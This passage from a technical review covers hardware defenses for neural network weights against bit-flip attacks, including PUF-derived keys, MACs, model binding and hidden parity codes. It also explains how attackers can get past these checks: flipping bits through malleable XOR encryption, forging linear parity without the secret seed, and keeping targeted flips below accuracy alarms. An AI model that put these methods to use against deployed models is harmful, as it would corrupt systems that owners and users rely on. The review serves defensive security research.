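An attacker who can flip stored weights may also be able to flip helper data. The code corrects a few such flips along with the noise. More flips produce a different key, so every tag check fails and the device stops working, but it does not accept altered weights. An attacker can also change the helper data in chosen places and observe whether the device still derives the right key, which can reveal bits of the secret. Sepúlveda and colleagues prevent this by hashing the helper data and mixing the result into the key, so any change to the helper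 data changes the key.

### A MAC over each block of weights

Once the chip has its key K, the PUF has no further part in the check. For a block of weights D at address A, belonging to version v of the model, the chip computes

T = MAC_K(A, v, D)

and stores T beside the block. It computes the tag again at each read and compares the two. The address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block elsewhere, as it does in Hely and colleagues' scheme.

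The comparison can be exact because both tags come from digital logic. A model with 125 million blocks needs 125 million MAC computations each time the accelerator reads the whole model, but the PUF produces only one key per start-up. Error correction can therefore be slow, since it adds only to the start-up time.

A 64-bit tag for every 64 one-byte weights adds 12.5% to the memory. Larger blocks save storage, as they do with response tags, but Maji, Lee and colleagues point out in *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* that if a single tag covered the whole model, a mismatch would force the device to fetch the whole model again.

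### Replay, version counters and integrity trees

The version number prevents replay. Without it, an attacker who had saved blocks of a faulty model could restore them with their tags after the publisher replaced the model. Rowhammer is poorly suited to this because it flips only weak cells, and the attacker would have to restore a whole block and its tag. Replay is a greater danger when the attacker can rewrite an external memory chip at will.

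In general-purpose memory, the usual defense gives each block its own counter, which goes up by one at each write and is part of the input to the MAC. An old block then fails the check because its tag was computed with an old count. The counters must also be protected from tampering. A 16 GB memory has about 268 million 64-byte blocks, so 8-byte counters would take up 2 GB, far more than a processor chip can hold.

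An integrity tree lets the counters stay in ordinary memory. The device groups them, for example eight to a node, and protects each node with a MAC that also depends on a counter for that node. It groups the node counters in the same way and continues until one counter remains, which it keeps on the chip. An attacker who restores an old block must also restore its old counter. The node's MAC then fails unless the attacker also restores that node's counter, and the same applies at each level up to the counter on the chip, which the attacker cannot restore.

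A tree with eight counters per node needs ten levels to cover 268 million blocks. Each write has to update a counter at every level, and each read has to check nodes upward until it reaches one that the chip has already verified and cached.

Weights need almost none of this, because they change only when someone installs a new model. One version number, stored in a single on-chip register, can cover the whole model. If the device loads its weights into DRAM at every start, a random version number can do the same job as the nonce in Hely and colleagues' scheme. Each block has only one value within a session, so an attacker who saves a block and restores it later changes nothing. A network's intermediate results change with every input, but an accelerator writes them in a known order and could derive their version numbers from the layer and the number of inputs processed so far.

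Weights that stay in flash storage with their tags are harder to protect, because the version number has to survive a restart. Sepúlveda and colleagues explain that it cannot safely stay in external memory, even with its own MAC, because an attacker can copy the entire memory and restore it later. They suggest keeping it in secure non-volatile memory on the chip or getting it from a trusted server, but concede that the first option might make the PUF pointless, because the chip could store its key in that memory too. This is less of a problem for weights. The version number has to be impossible to set back but does not have to be secret, so the chip can record it in a row of one-time fuses, blowing one at each model update. Sixty-four fuses would allow 64 updates, which may be enough for a model but far too few for a processor's working memory.

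### SEPUFSoC on programmable hardware

Sepúlveda and colleagues built a complete system of this kind, SEPUFSoC, for chips with one or more ordinary processor cores. An authentication controller sits between each core and the bus that leads to external memory. A central PUF unit sends keys to the controllers over a separate connection. When a core writes a line of memory, its controller computes a 64-bit MAC over the line and its address with SipHash, a fast keyed hash function for short messages. When a core reads the line back, the controller recomputes the MAC. If the two MACs differ, the controller blocks the data and interrupts the processor. A supervising core checks any newly downloaded program by conventional means, such as a digital signature, before the controllers compute MACs for it.

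SEPUFSoC has no version counters, and Sepúlveda and colleagues acknowledge that it would not notice an old line restored with its old MAC.

They implemented the design on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and measured what it added. Lookup tables are the small blocks that carry out an FPGA's logic, and flip-flops each store one bit.

| Component | Flip-flops | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
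| System without protection | 9,421 | 10,919 |
| Authentication controller | 1,796 | 1,934 |
| PUF unit | 1,306 | 1,947 |
| Increase | 33% | 36% |

Much of the increase comes from the small size of the original system, since a controller of this size would add little to a large accelerator.

Each MAC takes 14 clock cycles, ten for SipHash and four for the bus. Five of the eight test programs slowed down by less than 2%, the CoreMark benchmark by 4.4%, a set of mathematical routines by 12.5% and a sorting program by 25.4%. The slow programs write many single bytes, and for each one the controller has to fetch the whole line, check it, change it and compute a new MAC. Weights would avoid this delay because, after loading them, the device only reads them. The measurements are also based on the assumption that only half of the memory traffic needs protection, whereas an accelerator would have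 to check every weight it reads.

An accelerator also reads far more data than these test programs. Sepúlveda and colleagues calculated that one controller running at 100 MHz would take up 27,797 square micrometers on a custom chip in an older 65-nanometer process. Its SipHash circuit takes ten cycles to check a 16-byte line, so it can check at most 160 MB per second. A language model with eight billion 8-bit weights reads nearly all of them for each word fragment it produces, or about 80 GB per second at ten fragments a second. Checking all of that data would take 500 controllers, which would occupy about 14 square millimeters in the same process. Larger blocks and a faster clock would reduce the number considerably.

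AEGIS, an earlier secure processor, also combined a PUF with MACs. According to Sepúlveda and colleagues, it slowed programs by at least 30% and could execute some altered instructions before it finished checking them. A late check is less dangerous for weights, because an accelerator could compute with unchecked weights and hold back its output until all the tags have passed.

Sepúlveda and colleagues evaluated SEPUFSoC's resource use and speed. They argue that it is secure but report no test in which someone altered the memory.

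### A neural network chip that checks its own weights

Maji and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University built and attacked a 28-nanometer accelerator chip. It has a cryptographic check but no PUF, and they do not say where its key comes from. The chip reads 8-bit weights from external DRAM and is meant for uses such as smart cards that recognize a thumbprint.

The check needs no separate tags. Before encrypting the model, its owner sets the lowest bit of each weight so that the weight has an even number of ones. A weight of 84, or 01010100, has three ones and becomes 85, or 01010101. This check alone would miss two flipped bits in the same weight, but encryption makes it much stronger. The owner takes 64 weights at a time, puts their top bits in one row, their second bits in another and so on, and encrypts each row with a small cipher called Craft. If an attacker flips any encrypted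 bit, decryption scrambles the whole row, which holds one bit from each of the 64 weights. Each weight then still has an even number of ones with probability 1/2, so all 64 pass with probability (1/2)⁶⁴, the same as for a 64-bit tag.

The scheme reduces the precision of each weight by one bit, but Maji and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy in their thumbprint network. Encryption also depends on the address, so an attacker cannot move blocks around. But the design as they describe it has no version number, so an old block restored to its old address would decrypt correctly.

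With the protections switched off, they placed an electromagnetic probe over the chip, searched for its most vulnerable spot, and made the network misclassify its inputs. With the protections on, they made 100,000 attempts each against the model, the inputs and the computation, and the chip detected all of them. A second mechanism, which uses the cipher as a sensor for electrical glitches, covered the computation. With no misses in 100,000 attempts, the true miss rate for faults of this kind is very probably below about 3 in 100,000. The much smaller figure of (1/2)⁶⁴ depends on the strength of the cipher, and no experiment could confirm it directly.

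The protections add 5.9% to the chip's area and raise its energy use by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules for each multiplication and addition. These figures were measured on a low-power chip with 16 processing elements running at 25 MHz, so they do not carry over directly to a data-center accelerator, but they show that an accelerator can decrypt and check every weight it reads. A PUF could supply the key without changes to the rest of the design.

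### NEUROPULS and its photonic accelerator

NEUROPULS, a European Union research project that began in January 2023, aims to combine PUFs with an accelerator that computes with light. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, in which laser light passes through many tiny optical components. Manufacturing differences in these components alter the light's strength and phase, and detectors turn the result into response bits. The electronic chip that controls the accelerator has its own SRAM PUF. So far, the researchers have demonstrated a photonic PUF made of ring-shaped light guides that runs at 25 Gbit/s, but the security services are mostly proposals.

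One use of the key is to keep the network secret. The owner sends the network to the device encrypted, and the hardware decrypts it with the PUF-derived key and loads it into the accelerator without exposing it to software. Frank, Schmid and colleagues, in *Secure Data-Binding in FPGA-based Hardware Architectures utilizing PUFs*, built a memory encryption system and measured 0.58 microseconds per read or write. Their system was also designed for secrecy, not for detecting changes.

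The service that bears on integrity is remote attestation, in which a verifier elsewhere checks the device's memory. The verifier sends a time stamp t and a challenge c₁. The device computes the response r₁ and uses r₁ and t to generate a random order in which to read its memory in chunks m₁, m₂ and so on. It then builds up a hash, using each response as the next challenge:

- first chunk: h₁ = HASH(m₁, r₁)
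- next response: rᵢ₊₁ = PUF(rᵢ)
- next chunk: hᵢ₊₁ = HASH(mᵢ₊₁, rᵢ₊₁, hᵢ)

The verifier repeats the calculation with its own copy of the memory and a mathematical model of the PUF. It accepts the device if the final hash matches and arrives within a time limit. The limit is meant to stop malicious software from moving itself around in memory to avoid the check. A flipped weight would change the final hash, but the verifier would detect the change only at the next attestation, and the device could use the damaged weights until then.

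Pavanello and colleagues state that the method assumes an ideally reliable strong PUF and a verifier with a model of it. Both assumptions are demanding. If the device read ResNet-18's weights in 64-byte chunks and used a 128-bit response for each, about 23 million response bits would all have to be correct, because a single error would change the final hash and make an honest device fail. The PUF also has to be easy for the verifier to model but hard for an attacker to model. Delvaux and colleagues had already criticized an earlier authentication scheme for requiring this combination.

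In July 2025, *Security layers for neuromorphic photonic accelerators* (Warrender, 2025), an article with contributions from the project's researchers, still listed resistance to machine learning, noise in real systems and integration with the accelerator as open challenges. It described simulating photonic PUFs within a complete computer as an opportunity for future research.

### The April 2026 survey

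*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) makes the broadest claims for PUFs in this area. It surveys ways to protect AI models on small connected devices and rates silicon PUFs' support for model integrity as "moderate" to "strong". Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi propose tying a hash of the model to a PUF-derived key, so that the device runs the model only if both the hardware and the model are as expected. They give the highest rating to the Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that records hashes of the software a computer loads, but they think it is too expensive and uses too much power for the smallest devices.

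No experiment in the survey supports these ratings. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi report no measurements of their own, and for the claim about tying model hashes to keys they cite a 2022 review of hardware-assisted machine learning. Their table of representative PUF studies covers new PUF materials, authentication and the transmission of sensor data, but none of those studies tests whether a PUF detects altered network weights. They rate ring-oscillator PUFs, which compare the speeds of nominally identical circuits, "strong" for model integrity because the device's identity is hard to imitate, but a genuine device can still run damaged weights. In their conclusion, they call the weak integration of PUFs with checks on AI models an open research gap, which describes the evidence more fairly than the ratings do.

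Even if the proposal works as described, a hash checked only when the model loads would miss a bit that Rowhammer flips later. The device would have to repeat the check while the model runs, as SEPUFSoC and the chip by Maji and colleagues do.

### What a physical response adds to a hash

To compute a PUF response tag, a device already needs a hash circuit that could compute a MAC if it had a key, so it is not obvious why the device should send the hash through a PUF. Doing so adds noise to every tag, whereas a key-based design must handle noise only once each time the device starts. It also slows the check if the PUF is slow. Sepúlveda and colleagues note that measuring ring oscillators takes several hundred clock cycles, while their whole MAC takes 14.

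Supporters of PUFs usually reply that stored keys are vulnerable. Delvaux and colleagues explain that non-volatile memory holds a secret permanently in a robust electrical form, which attackers have learned to read, and that protective circuits such as a mesh of sensing wires are expensive. This is a good reason to use a PUF, but it applies equally to a PUF that only produces a key. The two designs differ while the chip is running, when a derived key sits in a register. SEPUFSoC assumes that nobody can read the key there or on its way to the controllers. An attacker who does can compute a valid tag for any altered block on that chip. With response tags there is no key to steal, and a leaked response is valid for only one block. This advantage disappears if the attacker can send challenges to the PUF directly or learn to predict its responses. Someone who can read a chip's internal registers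 may also be able to tamper with the tag comparison, in which case neither kind of tag helps.

The other reply is that an arbiter PUF is much smaller than a hash circuit. But this saves space only if the design leaves out the hash, and without the hash some flipped bits hardly affect the response. SEPUFSoC also gives little reason to expect a large saving in practice, since its PUF unit used slightly more lookup tables than the entire authentication controller, including SipHash. This comparison somewhat understates the saving from response tags, because the PUF unit also has to reconstruct an exact key, and a tag that tolerated a few wrong bits could omit some of that circuitry.

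A key also lets the publisher compute tags in advance, which it cannot do with response tags. The secret S in a fuzzy extractor can be any number, so a manufacturer can choose it at enrollment and give the resulting key to the publisher. The publisher can then compute tags for that chip before the model leaves its servers, so the check that detects a flipped bit in DRAM will also detect a change during the download or in flash storage. But the manufacturer or publisher would have to guard a list of every chip's key, and a thief who copied the list could forge tags for all the chips.

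## Weights altered so that they work on one chip only

To prevent copying, a publisher can also use a PUF to scramble the weights themselves, so that only the responses of one particular chip can restore them. *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) considers makers of industrial machines, whose competitors may clone a machine's hardware and then copy its neural networks.

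Binding determines which chip can run a model, whereas an integrity check determines whether the weights on that chip are still the original ones. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list binding next to runtime integrity checks among the benefits of PUFs, which might lead a reader to expect a bound model to resist tampering as well. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* makes the related point that designers of such systems need to specify whether the attacker wants to steal the model, tamper with it or put it out of service.

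### Encrypting weights with PUF responses

In Dorfmeister and colleagues' method, the publisher chooses a layer and randomly selects some of its weights. For each selected weight w, it draws a random challenge c and obtains the response f(c) of the customer's PUF, which must have as many bits as the weight. It then replaces the weight with

p = w ⊕ f(c)

A helper file records the position of each encrypted weight and its challenge, but not the response. When the customer's machine loads the model, it sends each challenge to its own PUF and computes p ⊕ f(c). This restores w, because XORing with the same string twice cancels out. A cloned machine gets a different response, so when it tries to decrypt the weight, it in effect encrypts it a second time.

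The method encrypts only some of the weights to save time. Dorfmeister and colleagues prefer that a copied model give poor answers rather than fail to run, because the thief may find the problem harder to diagnose. They assume the thief has the model file and knows the method but can't query the PUF. They exclude attacks on hardware, so their claims don't cover lasers or Rowhammer.

They tested the method on four small networks, which recognized handwritten digits, items of clothing, spoken commands and the sentiment of film reviews. They simulated an XOR arbiter PUF, which combines the outputs of several arbiter chains. They encrypted up to 40% of one layer in steps of five percentage points, using ten random selections of weights. Accuracy fell significantly in all four networks at 5%, and the review classifier's accuracy fell to chance level at 10–20%. They conclude that encrypting about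 20% of a layer is enough. The digit classifier regained its original accuracy on the simulated target machine, but decryption failed on two simulated clones.

That full recovery requires responses that repeat exactly, since each wrong response bit makes a weight bit wrong. The helper file also takes 12 bytes per encrypted weight, three times the size of a 32-bit weight. For the digit classifier at 20%, the paper gives a total of 2.3 MiB, but 12 bytes for each of about 20,000 weights comes to only 0.23 MiB.

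Partial encryption has a weakness even as copy protection, because a thief with some of the original training data can retrain the damaged model until it works again. Dorfmeister's institute, SCCH (2024), calls such fine-tuning attacks a major threat to partially encrypted models.

### One flipped bit in an encrypted weight

The weight of 85 from the earlier examples shows what this encryption does to a flipped bit. The PUF response here is invented.

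| Step | Bits | As an integer |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight, w | 01010101 | 85 |
| PUF response, f(c) | 11001010 | – |
| Stored weight, p = w ⊕ f(c) | 10011111 | −97 |
| Stored weight after its top bit flips | 00011111 | 31 |
| Recovered weight | 11010101 | −43 |

The recovered weight is −43, exactly what the same flip would have produced without encryption. This holds for any pattern of flips. If e has a 1 wherever a stored bit flips and a 0 elsewhere, the chip recovers

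(p ⊕ e) ⊕ f(c) = w ⊕ e

The response cancels out and the attacker's change remains. Cryptographers call such encryption malleable, meaning that someone without the key can change the decrypted data in a predictable way. The chip does not detect the change, because every string of eight bits is a possible weight and the chip has no record of the correct one.

Dorfmeister and colleagues point out that XOR with a random key achieves perfect secrecy if the key is as long as the data and is used only once. The encrypted weights are still malleable, because flipping a bit in one flips the same bit after decryption. To detect such a change, the chip would need an additional check, such as a MAC over the encrypted weights with another key from the same PUF.

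An attacker who has an unencrypted copy of the model can search it for the bits that do the most damage when flipped, then flip the bits at the same positions in the encrypted file. With Rowhammer, each weak cell tends to flip in only one direction, so the attacker also has to know whether the stored bit is 0 or 1. Encryption may have inverted it, but anyone who can read the encrypted file can look up its value.

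An attacker can often avoid the encryption, because the test program decrypts the whole model when it loads and leaves it decrypted in main memory, where a bit flip changes the plain weight directly. Dorfmeister and colleagues suggest decrypting each weight only while the network uses it, which would slow the network down. A flip in the encrypted copy would still carry over to the decrypted weight as shown in the table, and most of the weights would never have been encrypted.

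An attacker can also flip bits in the helper file. Flipping one bit of a challenge can change many bits of the response, and therefore many bits of the weight. If the flipped bit is in a recorded position, the chip decrypts the wrong weight, which scrambles that weight and leaves the intended one encrypted.

A different cipher would change the kind of damage. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) combines a PUF with permutation, which moves data around, and diffusion, which spreads the influence of each bit over many others. If decryption spreads errors in the same way, an attacker can no longer flip just the sign of one weight. The chip would still run with the scrambled weights unless it checked for errors, as Maji and colleagues' accelerator does by testing whether each weight has an even number of ones.

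Binding offers some protection against bit flips by hiding the weights. Progressive bit search requires access to the weights, so an attacker who has only the encrypted file would have to guess which bits matter. The benefit is small if the publisher also distributes the model openly or leaves most of it unencrypted, or if an attack such as CoarseHammer requires only the model's architecture.

### Other ways to tie a network to a chip

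Jiang and colleagues (2025) alter the parameters of a network's normalization layers instead of its weights. A normalization layer brings the values in each channel to a common range, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. According to the survey *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, the method modulates the layers' parameters with a credential built from a PUF, so the model is accurate only on authorized devices. The survey gives no accuracy figures.

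The idea resembles the "passport" methods that *CHIP* (2025) describes, which modulate a network's scale and shift to prove who owns it. A correct credential shows that the chip is the right one. As the survey describes the scheme, it does not compare the other weights with a reference, so a network with a flipped sign bit in one of those weights would still run with the correct scale and shift.

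Rajendran and colleagues use a PUF key to rearrange a binary network, in which every weight is a single bit. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) explains that each bit of a 256-bit key determines whether two neighboring columns of weights are swapped. The right chip swaps them back. If a stored weight bit flips before then, the weight still ends up in its proper column, but with the opposite sign.

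Shao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *IMCE*, perform the XOR inside a memory array that also does the network's multiplications. A cloud server records the chip's challenge-response pairs, encrypts the weights with the responses, and later sends the chip only the challenges. The chip regenerates the key from its PUF and never has to write decrypted weights back to memory. Each memory cell has two transistors, one for the encrypted bit E and one for its opposite. For an input bit I and a key bit K, the cell outputs

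I·K·(1 − E) + I·(1 − K)·E = I·(K ⊕ E) = I·W

where W is the original weight bit. They tested the scheme with MobileNet V3, a small image classifier that scored over 90% on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Encrypting any one of five layers reduced its accuracy to below 10%. With the right key, accuracy was almost the same as before encryption, but when fewer than 95% of the key bits were correct, it fell below 30%.

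One wrong key bit inverts a stored bit in every cell of a row, because all weights in the row share that key bit. One flipped memory bit affects only a single cell, so this steep drop does not show that the design is sensitive to every error. The formula shows that the cell uses only one of its two transistors for a given key bit. If one transistor changes state, the weight bit is wrong only when the key selects that transistor. A circuit could detect the change by checking that the two transistors still hold opposite values, though it would miss a fault that flipped both. Shao and colleagues do not describe such a check.

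*Machine Learning Model Watermarking through DRAM PUFs*, a 2025 Virginia Tech thesis, uses memory errors to watermark a neural network. During training, the model's parameters sit in DRAM with its refresh turned off. Some cells lose their charge and flip, in a pattern specific to that memory device, and training continues with the altered values. The thesis reports that this embeds a robust watermark without any change to the training code. The owner of a stolen model could then point to the pattern as evidence. Robustness helps against a thief who alters the model to remove the watermark, but an integrity check needs a mark that small changes destroy. If this watermark survives deliberate changes, it will probably also survive 13 flipped bits.

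Dorfmeister and colleagues describe an earlier method in which Zhao and colleagues (2017) likewise trained a network around the errors of one DRAM module. They wanted the network to be less accurate on any other module, which required training it separately for each module.

*Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions* (Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues, 2025) describes the photonic chip that comes closest to tying the response to the weights. The chip helps to restore a signal distorted by 25 km of optical fiber. Its programmable optical filters split the light by frequency, and a small digital filter, trained on 10,000 symbols, completes the restoration. Manufacturing differences shift the phase of the light in the optical filters, so training produces different digital weights for different chips. The phase settings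 are the challenge, and the trained weights, converted to a 256-bit key, are the response.

The group recorded 125 phase settings 60 times each on a commercial chip and combined the recordings to represent two, three or four filters working in parallel. With three filters, and settings at least 0.6 radians apart, they estimated an equal error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is the error rate at the threshold where the verifier is as likely to accept a wrong device as to reject the right one. They made the estimate by fitting curves to the measured distances, and used different settings on one chip to represent different chips.

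Sarantoglou and colleagues did not test whether altering the weights changes the key. It should, if the alteration is large enough and the device recomputes the key from the weights it is using. The verifier could then compare the new key with the one recorded at enrollment, but the comparison has to tolerate noise, so small alterations would pass. None of the other designs, as described, allows even this limited check, so they would run with the altered weight.

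### Accuracy as an alarm

A defender of binding could reply that damage to a network shows up as lower accuracy. Dorfmeister and colleagues' decryption routine ends by measuring the model's accuracy on test data. If the device refused to run a model that scored below a set threshold, it would reject a badly bound copy and would also detect the 13 flips that reduce ResNet-18's accuracy to chance. The device would need labeled test data, and it would have to repeat the test to catch flips that occurred after loading.

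A targeted attack can stay below the threshold. Suppose a network inspects factory parts with 97% accuracy, and an attacker wants it to pass one rare defect that appears in one image out of 1,000. If the attack changes no other answers, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test on 1,000 new images would find, on average, about 30 errors before the attack and at most 31 after it. The count would vary by about five between tests anyway, so an alarm set to go off at 31 errors would stop an undamaged machine nearly half the time.

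The device could instead use the same images every time and compare each answer with a recorded one. This removes the random variation, but it reveals the attack only if the images include the rare defect. An attacker who knows the test images can also reject any flip that changes the answer for any of them.

Published attacks are not yet this precise. When Rakin, He and colleagues made ResNet-18 classify every hen as a goose, accuracy on the remaining classes fell by about ten percentage points, which careful testing would probably have revealed. Misclassifying every hen lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, because hens are one of 1,000 classes. The loss on the other classes was a side effect, which a better search might reduce.

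Accuracy is an especially poor indicator of damage in a partially encrypted model. Dorfmeister and colleagues hope to limit the loss of accuracy on a cloned machine to a few percentage points, so that a thief does not immediately see how the protection works. If a thief studying the model can miss a loss of that size, the owner of a damaged machine could easily miss it too.

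## Detecting flipped weights without a PUF

Several defenses detect flipped weights without a PUF, and some also repair them. They compute short signatures over the weights, hide error-correcting bits in them, or monitor the chip while it runs. Each defense relies on a stored signature, a key or an alarm threshold, and an attacker who can read or change that value may be able to bypass the check. A PUF is worth adding only if it protects that value better than simpler methods do.

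### Signatures over groups of weights

Two defenses from 2021, RADAR and HASHTAG, recompute signatures of the weights while the network runs and compare them with signatures recorded from the intact model. *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) describes both briefly. RADAR divides the weights into groups and keeps a two-bit checksum for each, while HASHTAG keeps hashes of the layers most sensitive to flipped bits.

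RADAR interleaves its groups and masks the weights in them. In a simplified version of the masking, the device multiplies each weight in a group by +1 or −1, following a secret pattern, adds up the results and keeps only the two bits of the sum that are worth 128 and 256. Flipping one sign bit changes the sum by 128, so the first of these bits always changes. Without the secret pattern, an attacker could always make two flips cancel by changing one sign bit from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, but with the pattern, this works only half the time. The checksum is weaker for lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit of a weight changes the sum by 64, which the device detects only half the time.

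With 512 weights in each group, such checksums would need only 5.7 kB for ResNet-18 and about 4 MB for a language model with eight billion weights. A cryptographic hash is much harder to evade, but HASHTAG hashes only the layers it ranks as sensitive, so an attacker who knows the ranking can look for damaging bit flips in the other layers.

### Error-correcting codes

Server memory often uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores parity bits to detect and repair errors. A common code adds 8 parity bits to each 64-bit word. It can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three flips in the same word can cause it to change a correct bit by mistake, and four can go undetected.

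BCH codes, a more powerful family, can correct many errors in one codeword, which consists of the data bits and their parity bits. In a codeword of n bits, correcting t errors takes at most about t × log₂ n parity bits, or seven bits per error if n is 127. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue against ECC for weights, because an attacker can concentrate flips in one codeword and the memory needed for parity grows with every additional flip the code must correct. The paper also considers encoding or scrambling the stored weights to make them harder to target, and concludes that this only delays an attack.

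*SANAI*, another 2026 paper with Rahaman as first author, is more favorable to ECC. Its method stores the parity bits inside the weights, so they take up no extra memory.

### Parity bits hidden in the weights

Flipped bits do far more damage in some layers than in others. *SANAI*, a paper from a University of Florida group, finds the fragile layers of an image classifier by flipping 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. It then protects only the top three to five bits of each weight in the most fragile layers, up to a chosen share of the model's weights. Its stronger code can take the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in all, and add 88 parity bits that correct up to 12 errors. A lighter code takes 96 bits from 24 weights and adds 32 parity bits that correct up to four errors.

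The parity bits replace the lowest bits of weights in less fragile layers, where small changes hardly affect accuracy. In the simplest version, the device generates a stream of random-looking bits from a secret key, XORs each parity bit with the next bit of the stream, and writes the result over the lowest bit of a weight. If the parity bit is 1 and the stream bit is 0, a weight of 84 (01010100) becomes 85 (01010101). Recovering the parity bits requires the same key, because a wrong key produces the correct value for each bit only half the time. The main software version uses a related method to hide up to five bits in each weight. The remaining layers have room for the parity bits of at most about 48% of a model's weights.

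### How the key scatters the weights

Progressive bit search tends to choose many weights from the same part of an early layer. If neighboring weights share a codeword, these flips can easily exceed what the code can correct. The key therefore also determines a random order of the weights. If π(i) is the position of weight i in that order and G is the number of weights per codeword, the weight goes to codeword number

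⌊π(i) / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 24 weights per codeword, two neighbors at positions 50 and 7,000 in the new order would end up in codewords 2 and 291.

An attacker without the key does not know which weights share a codeword. The paper gives an example with 1,000 codewords, each able to tolerate four errors, and an attacker who flips ten bits in one region. If neighboring weights share a codeword, five of those flips are enough to overload it. If the key scatters the weights across codewords, the chance that any codeword receives five or more flips is about one in four billion.

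The group tested this with 500 flips that progressive bit search chose in an 8-bit ResNet-18. When neighbors shared codewords, 22 codewords had more than four errors and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When the key scattered neighbors across codewords, the same flips put at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy returned to 94.9%. The table lists this result with several others. AttentionBreaker is an attack that searches for sign bits whose flips make a language model produce gibberish.

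| Model and test | Attack | Accuracy before | After attack | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 500 flips, progressive bit search | 95.1% | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 500 flips, progressive bit search | 79.3% | 9.9% | 64.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 500 flips, progressive bit search | 84.2% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 10 flips, AttentionBreaker | 71.0% | 27.0% | 71.0% |
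| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 160 flips, SilentStriker | 70.0% | 37.0% | 70.0% |

The success rate of the targeted attack T-BFA fell from 93–98% to 0–8%. But the two compact classifiers, MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0, recovered poorly even with the stronger code. One result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet seems to contain a mistake. The paper lists five codewords with too many errors to correct, but the code can correct four errors per codeword, and the paper gives two as the highest number in any codeword.

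Flips outside the protected layers are a more basic problem. ResNet-18 on ImageNet ended at 1.5% accuracy even though the code repaired every protected codeword, because it could not repair flips in the other 90% of the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered from ten flips only when at least 30% of its weights were protected. At 10% and 20%, the attacked layer was just outside the protected share, and accuracy stayed at 27%.

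The code cannot detect such flips either. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, it detected and corrected every set of 1 to 100 sign flips in protected layers, with 20 trials per set size. It raised no false alarms on nearly 12 million codewords of the intact model.

### The 12% limit on bit errors

*SANAI* reports that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers flip at random, twice the rate that earlier hidden codes could handle. Some models lost more, such as the image classifier ViT-B/16, whose accuracy fell from 85.6% to 77.9%. *SANAI* tested language models only up to a flip rate of 8%, and the two smallest had already broken down at that rate.

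These figures assume that errors affect only the protected layers, not the layers that carry the parity. Each codeword of the stronger code then has 48 exposed bits. At an error rate of 12%, a codeword contains about six errors on average, and about one in 290 has more than 12 errors, the most the code can correct. At 20%, the share of failed codewords rises to 15%.

The paper describes the assumption as suitable for low-voltage memory and Rowhammer. But Rowhammer isn't confined to the protected layers, and an attacker who knows the scheme might target the others on purpose. The group also tested ResNet-18 with errors in the parity-carrying layers, and accuracy was still 89.3% at an error rate of 12%. This is surprising because a codeword with 136 exposed bits would contain about 16 errors on average. Scattering spreads errors evenly but doesn't reduce their average number, so it can't explain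 the result by itself.

The 12% limit matters less than it sounds for detecting attacks, because deliberate attacks usually flip tens or hundreds of bits among millions. Flips in the parity also harm detection less than they harm repair, since they usually cause a false alarm.

### Attackers who know the code

The group also tested attackers who know how the code works. Each codeword in the stronger code covers 12 weights and can correct 12 errors, so the code can repair the protected layers even if an attacker flips every sign bit in them. In one test, an attack designed to account for the correction flipped 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the code repaired them all. However, this attack targeted only the most fragile layer, which was protected. An attacker who knew that about 60% of the weights had no protection could look for targets there instead.

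To overload a codeword, an attacker has to flip a second bit in at least one of its weights. In Qwen2-0.5B, an attacker needed about 600 well-placed errors to match the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected model, even when neighboring weights shared codewords and the attacker knew the layout. With keyed scattering, 1,300 errors did no damage if the attacker lacked the key, but ruined the model if the attacker had it.

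### A checker circuit that adds 0.41% to the chip

The group also designed a small circuit that checks weights as the accelerator reads them. The circuit uses a different code from the software version. This code covers 16 weights at a time and stores 14 parity bits in their lowest bits. In simulation, the circuit detected all 70,192 injected single-bit flips and raised no false alarms on 100 images.

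The circuit adds 0.41% to the area and 0.63% to the dynamic power of an accelerator with an 8 × 8 array of processing elements, and it adds no latency. These figures cover only detection; software handles repair, because correcting weights in the circuit would require a buffer as large as the whole weight file. The test network was small, with 140,384 weights in on-chip memory. The checker handles one weight per clock cycle, so an accelerator that reads hundreds of weights per cycle would need many copies of it.

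The intended attacker can write to the stored weights, for example through compromised software, but can't read the secret seed, which is stored in fuses on the chip. The circuit XORs the parity with a stream of bits z generated from this seed, so that an attacker who changes the weights cannot simply compute new parity. This protection fails because the code is linear. If P(m) is the parity of the data bits m, and e has a 1 wherever the attacker flips a data bit, then

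P(m ⊕ e) = P(m) ⊕ P(e)

The memory holds s = P(m) ⊕ z. The attacker can compute P(e) from the public code and flip the corresponding parity bits, which gives

s ⊕ P(e) = P(m ⊕ e) ⊕ z

This is correct for the altered weights, so the circuit's check passes. The attacker doesn't need to know z. The XOR-encrypted weights in the previous section have the same weakness.

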